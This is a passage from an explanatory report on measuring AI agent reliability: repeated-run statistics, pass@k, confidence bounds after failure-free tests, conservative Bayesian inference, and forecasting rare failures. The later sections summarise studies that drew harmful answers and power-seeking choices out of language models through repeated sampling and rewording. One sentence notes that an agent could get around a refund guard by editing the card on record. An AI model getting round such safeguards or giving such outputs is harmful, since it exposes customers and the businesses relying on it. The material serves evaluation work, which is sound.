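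If the tester spends the 1,000 runs on 1,000 different demands, the standard error is 0.44 points for both agents. New demands are therefore at least as good as repeats for estimating the failure probability, provided they cost no more. They often do cost more, since somebody has to set up the customer's records and work out the right outcome. If preparing a demand costs c_d and a run costs c_r, the tester gets the smallest standard error for the money with

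k = √( (c_d / c_r) · (σ_w² / σ_b²) ).

If preparing a task costs 20 times as much as running it once, and the variance is split equally between tasks and between runs of the same task, then four or five runs per task give the most precise estimate for a given budget.

Telling the two agents apart requires repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a guide to planning benchmarks, uses three runs per item because a single run cannot separate run-to-run noise from real differences between items. If each of the invented agents failed 20 times in 1,000 runs, agent A's failures would all be on 2 demands, while agent B's would be spread over about 18.

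Repeated runs of the same task sometimes agree and sometimes differ widely. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent built on the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

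The variance formula can also show roughly how much of the variance in an agent's results is within tasks, meaning between attempts at the same task. Over ten rounds, DeepSWE-preview, using the R2E-Gym scaffold, completed 34.4% of repairs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. The standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points if every repair had been equally hard for the agent, and zero if it had always had the same result on the same repair. So about half the variance was within tasks, though ten rounds are too few to estimate that share precisely.

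Two mistakes can make an agent look more like agent A than it is. The first is using a broken test. An agent will fail every time on a task whose answer key is wrong, and Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The second is running all the repeats at once. If the payment system goes down for ten minutes while the tester runs one refund task ten times, all ten runs will fail. The tester should restore the records before every run and spread the runs over time.

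### At least one success, or all successes

Two common benchmark scores summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a task has c successes in m runs, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

averaged over all tasks. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a task with 8 successes in 10 runs, pass@2 is 98% and pass^2 is 62%.

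The gap between the scores depends on how the failures are distributed. The table compares DeepSWE-preview's results with what the two extreme patterns would have produced at the same average.

| | One run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| If every repair were equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| If each repair always had the same result | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

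Pass@k is useful when you can tell which attempts succeeded and the failed ones do no harm. A programmer can have an agent try a repair five times, test each version and throw away the bad ones. The shop could do the same with draft replies if a program checked them before sending, but not with refunds, because once a run pays a stranger, the money is lost. Even for agent B, the drop from 2% to 0.04% requires the shop to notice every failure in time to undo it.

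Pass^k is the better guide when the same request is repeated and every failure matters. For example, an accounts department that has an agent prepare the same report each morning might want to know the chance of a week without a mistake.

Pass^k differs from reliability over k demands, which concerns k different requests. If customers' demands are independent, the chance that the next ten all get good service is 82% with either invented agent, although pass^10 is 98% for agent A. For DeepSWE-preview, the chance of completing five different repairs drawn at random is about 0.5%, not 15.5%. Pass^k is never lower than reliability over k independent demands drawn from the same distribution, and the more an agent resembles agent A, the more pass^k overstates that reliability.

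### Error bars for repeated runs

A tester who treats agent A's 1,000 runs as independent will report a standard error of 0.44 points when the right figure is 1.4. The remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought to the testing of language models. A cluster is a group of results that may resemble one another, such as all the runs of one demand. For N runs with results s_i and an average of s̄, the formula is

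clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/N²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs within the same cluster. When two runs of a demand both fail, their product is positive and the standard error grows. When runs are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If every demand has the same number of runs, there is a shortcut, which is to average the runs for each demand and treat the averages as n separate results.

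Miller found that accounting for clusters of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, wrongly attributes that increase to sampling the same item repeatedly. With k runs of each demand, accounting for clustering can increase the standard error by at most a factor of √k, or about 3.2 for ten runs.

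Miller also shows that each additional repeat helps less. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, running each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the temperature to get steadier results can backfire. On a true-or-false test with that same spread of chances, a model at temperature zero answers each question the same way every time, so a 60% chance of success becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. This removes run-to-run variation, in effect turning an agent B into an agent A, but it triples the variance between questions, which repeats cannot reduce.

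Under later guidance, testers should state which tasks their error bars cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions like them. The error bar for benchmark accuracy leaves out the variance between questions, because the questions are fixed. By the rough split above, DeepSWE-preview's average over ten rounds has a standard error of about 0.5 points for those 500 repairs and 1.6 points for similar repairs in general. Anyone deciding whether to use the agent needs the larger figure, though it still covers only work that resembles the benchmark.

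Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the hierarchical model in HiBayES. This method estimates each question's difficulty together with each model's ability. In tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. But it makes more assumptions about the data, some of which a tester can check.

These statistical models also separate the variance between questions from the variance within them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example where the average score alone doesn't show this difference. The tested language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about small tables, they tended to get the same result each time they tried a question, but their results differed more from question to question. On problems about whether an argument is valid,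 their results varied more across attempts at the same question and less between questions.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Some researchers think a single failure rate leaves out too much. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four dimensions that they found across aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors.

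Each agent tried every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made each tool call fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of tools and data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a model to check for broken rules. They scored the results on twelve measures, each from 0 to 1. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the corrected final results.

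| Dimension | Example of a measure | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Higher confidence on tasks that succeed (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54–0.75 |
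| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% could still have a high average. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability. The most accurate agent was also one of the two worst at telling its successes from its failures, with a score of 0.54.

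The gap between the gains in accuracy and reliability depends on the scale. From the lowest score to the highest, the distance left to a perfect result falls from 83 points to 20 for accuracy, about three quarters, and from 0.31 to 0.13 for reliability, more than half. Reliability still improves less, but the difference is smaller on this scale. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version, that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if the trend stayed linear. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

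Their measure of outcome consistency needs careful reading. For a task with success rate p̂ over five runs, it is

(2p̂ − 1)² = 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂),

averaged over tasks. This is the variance within tasks on a reversed scale, so an agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scored 0.80, while one with 66.5% accuracy scored 0.69. The same effect may help explain why smaller models often came out as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

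The score also depends on accuracy more than Rabanser and colleagues intend. An agent that fails 2% of the time must score at least 0.92, so agents A and B get similar scores, 1.00 and 0.92, even though they need such different treatment. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes in five runs. Other readers spotted the mistake, and the final version gives that task 0.36.

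The small number of airline tasks also makes the accuracy estimates less precise. For an agent with 80% accuracy, running 26 tasks five times each gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points if its failures are spread out like agent B's and 7.8 points if they are concentrated like agent A's. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark, and they acknowledge that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

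### One probability or several measures?

The best argument for using several measures is that agents with equal failure rates can need different remedies. Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, because developers can repair those tasks or keep the agent away from them. This preference depends on the tasks being identifiable. If the shop can recognise in advance the requests that agent A fails on, it can send them to a human, and agent A will not fail on the rest. If the shop can only recognise bad results afterwards, and can undo them, agent B is the better choice because a retry usually works.

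Rabanser and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet calculate the classical failure probability for agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so the definition of failure is unclear. Its users may ask for anything, so there is no fixed distribution of demands, and the surrounding software and data keep changing. These problems are serious for a general-purpose assistant but smaller for the invented shop, which can write down its refund rules, sample its own conversations and do both again when something changes.

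The shop can use the usage-weighted probability to estimate how many failures customers will meet. An overall reliability score of 0.87 cannot be converted into failures per thousand conversations. The score's equal weights are a default the researchers chose, whereas the operational profile takes its weights from what customers do. If the profile includes reworded requests and tool faults as often as they occur, the failure probability already covers much of robustness. The shop can deal with safety by estimating a separate probability for each grade of failure.

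Consistency and predictability are harder to include in the failure probability because they mainly affect what the shop can do about failures. If an agent's confidence predicts its mistakes well, the shop can pass low-confidence conversations to its staff and then measure the failure probability of the agent and staff together. The separate measures are therefore most useful for choosing and improving the system, while the failure probability is most useful for deciding whether the resulting system is good enough to launch.

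Part of the disagreement is over what "reliability" means. In the classical sense, an agent whose failure rate falls from 83% to 20% on the same mix of tasks has become far more reliable, even if its remaining failures are erratic. Rabanser and colleagues use "accuracy" for how often an agent fails and "reliability" for the nature of its failures. They accept that the distinction would matter less if failures became rare enough. For agents that work alone where the stakes are high, they put that threshold at a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%.

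## What can be claimed when testing finds few failures or none?

Suppose the invented shop improves its agent until 500 test conversations in a row go well. The measured failure rate is 0%, but the true rate is probably higher, since an agent that fails on average once in 500 conversations has a 37% chance of passing all 500 tests. The shop can calculate how high the failure probability could be before passing every test would be hard to explain as luck.

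### The bound after a clean test

For independent runs, the chance that all n succeed is again (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the shop needs a test so long that an agent at p would pass it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Failures a day at that rate, in a million runs |
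|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| Below 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 |

Supporting a claim that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. A company with a million runs a day could pass almost 30,000 tests without a failure and still have as many as 100 failures a day.

A longer test can allow for one failure. The shop then adds the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

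(1 − p)^n + n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

For a claim of 0.1%, n rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. The longer test is less likely to reject a good agent. An agent that fails on 0.01% of demands, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 74% chance of passing the first test and a 92% chance of passing the second. For an agent that fails at half the claimed rate, those chances are only 22% and 31%, so the shop will often reject an agent that meets its target.

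The shop has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it plans for 2,995 runs and extends the test to 4,740 only after seeing a failure, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has two chances to pass and does so 7.6% of the time. Restarting the test after every failure is worse, because by the fourteenth attempt that agent is more likely than not to have completed a test without a failure, which the shop could then report as if it were the only one.

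The count also assumes that each run tests a different demand and that the oracle is accurate. Ten clean runs on each of 300 demands make 3,000 clean runs, but if the agent always gets the same result on the same demand, they support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. If a judge catches only a share of failures, the bound has to be divided by that share, so 2,995 passes from a judge that catches 60% support a bound of 0.17%. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 9 of 50 invented promises, and for failures of that kind the same number of passes would support a bound of only 0.56%.

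### What the confidence refers to

The 95% describes the test, not the agent that passed it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) contrasts this classical confidence with Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the failure rate is below the bound given the results. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of an agent, of which 900 fail on 0.1% of runs and 100 never fail. About 45 of the 900 will pass the 2,995-run test, along with all 100 that never fail, so 31% of the versions that pass have the 0.1% failure rate.

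With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that the next m runs all succeed after n clean ones is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is barely more than a half. After 2,995 clean runs, the shop can be 95% sure that the failure probability is below 0.1%, but there is only an even chance that the next 2,995 conversations will all go well. These statements are compatible because the first allows any failure probability from zero to 0.1%, and an agent near the top of that range would probably fail at least once in another 2,995 conversations.

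To be 95% sure of a period without failures, the shop needs a failure-free test about 19 times as long. To cover one day of service, the shop would have to test 19,000 conversations, and a company with a million runs a day would have to test 19 million runs.

### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 used calculations like these to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability that some safety-critical systems require. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considered a civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. An assessor with no useful prior belief would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to expect an even chance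 of another billion hours without failure.

A stronger prior would shorten the test, so Littlewood and Strigini asked how strong it would have to be. They considered software that has run for a thousand hours without failure and must have a 50% chance of running for a million. In their two examples of priors that lead to this conclusion, the assessor had already given the software a 45.8% or 49.9% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the thousand hours of testing added almost nothing.

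They then looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. A developer's record gives only limited support. If all n previous projects met the target and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the software, which may not match the conditions it runs in. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one alone, but they judged it far from enough to justify the belief.

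Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the need for long testing either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system whose developers tried to repair each fault they found. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

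Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in ten billion hours on average, so testers would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also extrapolated the trend of improvement in six programs from an earlier experiment, and estimated that finding just the last bug before each program met the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

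They argued that running several separately written programs and taking a vote would not avoid the test. The very low failure rates claimed for such systems assume that the programs fail independently, and checking that assumption would take just as long as the test. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not show it.

### How far the argument applies to agents

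The argument depends on the target and on how quickly tests can run. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. With the same one-in-a-billion target, a system that receives ten inputs a second and is tested at that speed needs over a million years of testing. A system that receives one input a month needs 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. They considered the exception of little use for aircraft controls, which receive inputs constantly.

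Testing many copies at once is more practical for agents than for fault-tolerant computers. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of such a computer, but a company can run a thousand copies of an agent at once. If a conversation takes three minutes, a thousand copies would take 15 hours to complete the 299,572 runs needed to claim a failure rate of at most 0.001%. That rate is the strictest in the range Rabanser and colleagues suggest for agents working alone where stakes are high.

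Running the conversations is therefore easier than the rest of the test. The shop also needs 299,572 different, realistic demands and a correct verdict on each run. Experts took 11 minutes per run in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues. At that rate, reading all the runs would take about 55,000 hours. Butler and Finelli had already noted that checking a program's answer often takes longer than producing it.

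The old argument applies fully to rarer failures. To show that its agent reveals a customer's address to a stranger in fewer than one conversation in ten million, the shop would need about 30 million conversations without such a disclosure, which is more than 80 years of its ordinary traffic.

One response is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to claim ultra-high reliability for the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which an assessor could never assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Separate safety mechanisms must then provide the rest of the protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this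 way is very difficult.

### Starting from a partial belief

The main statistical approach when testing finds few failures or none is to use a prior that assumes only what the assessor can defend. Ordinary Bayesian updating needs a complete prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this requirement makes assessors add assumptions they have no evidence for. Those assumptions can determine the result when there are few or no failures in the data, though they may do no harm when there are many.

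In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that belief. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable result after the tests, so any other that fits would give at least as much confidence.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who, before testing, is 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The assessor wants to show that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000. Here θ is the prior confidence (0.75), ε is the bound on the failure probability that this confidence refers to (0.00001), and b is the target (0.0001).

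The worst prior puts all its weight on two points. Clean tests favour low failure rates, so the 75% does the least good if it all sits at the highest value allowed, ε. The other 25% does the most harm just above b, where the system misses the target but is as likely as possible to pass the tests. After n clean runs, the confidence that the system meets the target is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n ].

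With this belief, confidence reaches 95% after about 20,500 demands without a failure and 99% after about 38,800. The classical bounds require 29,956 and 46,050. The belief therefore reduces the number of tests needed by roughly a third at 95% and a sixth at 99%, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things.

The saving depends heavily on how strong the belief is. Suppose the invented shop wants to be 95% confident that its agent fails in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, and its partial belief is that the rate is at most 0.01%.

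| Prior confidence in 0.01% or better (invented) | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Classical bound, no prior | 2,995 |

A shop that is 90% confident before testing can stop after 830 conversations. A shop that is only 50% confident needs more conversations than the classical test requires, because the results must overcome its initial doubt as well as the possibility of luck.

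A prior that looks neutral can also be very optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. With this prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to give a 99% chance that the next 46 will all succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate, and use the most pessimistic prior that matches them. Reaching the same 99% then takes between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands without a failure. The difference comes from how the uniform prior spreads probability within each range.

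This comparison is harsh because the flat prior gives only a one-in-10,000 chance that the failure rate is below 0.01%. An assessor with good evidence would start from a more favourable belief and need fewer tests. But the comparison shows why "I assumed nothing" is a poor defence of a flat prior when there are no failures to outweigh that prior.

### The cost of a single failure

A failure can undo a partial belief completely. If the shop has said only that it is 90% confident of a failure rate of 0.01% or less, the prior that gives the least confidence after a failure puts all of that 90% at a rate of exactly zero. The failure rules out zero, so the shop has no guaranteed confidence, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad show that the same happens to forecasts of future runs. They argue that this result is not too cautious, because the assessor never stated a belief that the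 software was very good but imperfect, and the method cannot assume one.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding a lowest possible failure rate. For driverless cars, they suggest a minimum fatality risk of one in 10^15 per mile, since a tyre could burst even if the software were perfect. The shop might similarly assume a minimum of one failure per million conversations for its agent. With the 90% belief, one failure would then raise the number of runs needed from 830 to about 7,700. The classical requirement rises only from 2,995 to 4,740, so after one failure the shop needs more runs with its strong belief than without it. A lower minimum would raise the number further, and few people could say whether one in a million is the right minimum for an agent.

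If the shop fixes the cause of the failure, it will want to start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing.

### When tests may be correlated

All of these calculations assume that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao study the case where the assessor is nearly sure of this. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If the second is higher, failures and successes both come in clusters.

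In the extreme case, every run repeats the result of the one before. A thousand clean tests then tell the assessor no more than one. Write φ for the prior probability of positive correlation. The worst prior puts φ on a system that just misses the target and always repeats its first result, so the confidence after n clean runs becomes approximately

θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b) ].

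The last term does not shrink as n grows. The table applies the formula to the shop, assuming 90% confidence that the failure rate is 0.01% or lower and a target of 0.1%. It gives results for no doubt about independence and for a 2% doubt.

| Clean runs (invented example) | Confidence with no doubt | Confidence with a 2% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| 3,600 | 99.6% | 96.6% |
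| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 94.3% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.99% | 69% |

With the 2% doubt, confidence peaks at about 3,600 runs and then falls, even though every run has passed. An agent that fails on 0.01% of demands has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 runs without a failure, whereas an agent would almost always pass a test that cannot reveal failures. Long records without failures therefore start to suggest that the test is faulty. The demands may have been too easy, or the oracle may have missed the failures.

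Salako and Zhao found that even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion drawn from them. In one of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the system fails on fewer than 4.7 demands in 100,000. If the assessor instead assigns a prior probability of 0.35% to the results being positively correlated, the 99% bound rises to one demand in ten.

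Confidence falls partly because the worst-case method places the whole 90% at exactly 0.01%. An assessor who could defend some belief in much lower rates would see a smaller fall. If the software might be free of faults, as a simple reactor protection system might be, confidence never falls. But it still levels off, at 97.8% with the shop's other figures, because more of the same testing cannot remove doubt about the test itself.

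Salako and Zhao point out that a few failures may eventually lead to more confidence than a perfect record, because they prove that the tests don't all have to give the same result. The shop can also gather evidence without waiting for its agent to fail, by planting wrong refunds among the transcripts to see whether the judge catches them and by having someone else draw a second sample of demands from the log.

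In their model, each result depends directly only on the one before, and the strength of that dependence never changes. Conversations with language models could be more complicated, since an early mistake can stay in the context and affect later tasks. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, warn that ignoring such dependence may make estimates overconfident, and mention conservative Bayesian inference as one way to allow for it.

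### Where could a strong belief about an agent come from?

The mathematics of conservative Bayesian inference applies to any system that passes or fails, including an agent, but the prior belief it requires is hard to justify for an agent. For a reactor protection system, an assessor can point to a simple design, a strict development process and checks of the code. Zhao and colleagues say that machine learning rules out most established methods of this kind. A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that an engineer can read.

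The shop had earlier estimated a failure rate of 1.5%. To be 90% confident that the new version fails on at most 0.01% of demands, it would have to believe that its developers had probably removed at least 149 of every 150 failures. A good record with earlier agents would help, but even if four agents had all met the target, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule would justify only 83% confidence in the fifth. The shop would also need about 30,000 conversations without a failure from each of the four to know that they had met it.

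The method is still useful for checking other people's claims, because the formula can be solved for the prior confidence that a claim requires. If a supplier reports 1,000 clean conversations and says it is 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the shop can calculate that the supplier must have been at least 89% confident before testing that the rate was 0.01% or lower. The shop can then ask what that confidence was based on. The answer matters because, as Salako and Muhammad accept, prior confidence strongly influences the result when the claimed reliability is very high.

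For some failures, a strong belief may be reasonable. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence in a driverless car on its simpler safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, if these don't use machine learning and engineers can verify them by conventional means. The shop could put a short program between its agent and the payment system to block any refund that is larger than the order's price or goes to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. Engineers can check such a program thoroughly, but it protects the shop only if the agent can't get around it by first changing the card in the order record.

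That would support a strong prior about refunds paid to strangers, but not about false promises or bad advice, which never pass through the payment system. For those failures, the shop has little evidence beyond its test results, so quoting the classical bound is more honest.

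## Can very rare failures be estimated without waiting for them?

The invented shop cannot wait 80 years to find out whether its agent reveals an address to a stranger less than once in ten million conversations. Analysts in finance and manufacturing have the same kind of trouble with rare events, and statisticians have developed two main methods for estimating how often they happen. One is to measure how close ordinary cases come to failing and extrapolate, and the other is to make failures more common in a test by a known factor and correct the result for it. Researchers have recently tried both on language models.

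### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Papers on rare failures estimate at least three different quantities. Suppose agents A and B from the comparison of repeated runs have improved, and each now fails once in a million conversations. Agent A still fails every time on the same few requests, and agent B can still fail on any request.

| Quantity | In symbols | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
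| Chance of failing on one typical request | f(x) | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Share of requests that fail more often than not | total P(x) where f(x) > 50% | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Failure probability in use | Σ P(x) · f(x) | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

A tester who runs one typical request a billion times will conclude that agent A never fails, and will conclude the same about agent B after searching for requests that usually fail. Testers can work out how many customers will encounter a failure only from the failure probability in use, which is the hardest to measure because both the request and the reply vary.

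Models can look safe on a request until someone repeats it thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled tokens at random instead, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

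Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the worst of 25 rewordings. If all 26 wordings were equally common, the average chance would be at least 10 million times the estimate for the original. A very precise estimate for one wording can therefore be useless for predicting how often the model fails in real use.

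### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sample of requests and estimates each one's elicitation probability, f(x), which is the chance that it produces the behaviour in a single try. Even if no request in the sample produces the behaviour when tried once, some are more likely to than others. The method uses the highest probabilities in the sample to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

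It converts each f into a score, ψ = −log(−log f), and assumes that among the highest scores the share S of requests above a given score follows

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The analyst fits a and b to the ten highest scores. She forecasts the worst of n requests by setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and the formula corresponds to the Gumbel type.

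In an invented sample of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% have an f of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have an f of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the requests become ten times rarer. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then fail about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

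For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues estimated f for all of them on two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both, so they could forecast from a small subset and compare the result with a large one. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which takes a single pass through the model. They made three kinds of forecast:

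| Forecast | Average error, in factors of ten | Same, for a simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest f among n requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with f above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure in n requests (from 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. It underestimated the highest f in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake before a launch.

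When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the highest f were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were very far off. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed were off by a geometric mean factor of at least 3,000.

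The forecasts did better in a smaller test that counted any reply containing the key word, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. This test used repeated replies by Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 requests. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest f would exceed 50%. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. The forecast of the highest chance of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no set of instructions in the sample had raised that chance above 50%.

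The chance of at least one failure in n requests is one minus the reliability over n demands, so this forecast could in principle answer the invented shop's question. The shop would need a random sample of its own customers' messages, whereas these requests came from a model trying to provoke the behaviour. The method also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same, and it gives no margin of error, even though it uses only ten points and another sample could have a different top ten. The largest tests extended the line three factors of ten beyond the sample. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion would extend it six, with nothing to check the result against.

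### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling, which earlier corrected for a test with the wrong mix of tasks, can also correct for a model that someone has deliberately made worse. Let m(y) be the chance that the real model gives reply y, and a(y) the chance that an altered model gives it. The tester draws N replies from the altered model and calculates

estimate of f = (1/N) · Σ [ m(y_i) / a(y_i) ] · fail(y_i),

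where fail(y_i) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the invented agent has a one in a million chance of wrongly promising a refund when it replies to a particular message, and the altered model does so one time in ten. If the alteration multiplies the chance of every such reply equally, each failure gets a weight of 0.00001. A thousand runs of the altered model produce about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of one in a million with a relative error of 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 111 million runs to reach the same relative error.

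Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, first set out the problem for language models in a deliberately simple form. They had the model always choose the most likely next token and varied only the input. They then estimated how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that did so and weighted each one to account for how unlikely it was.

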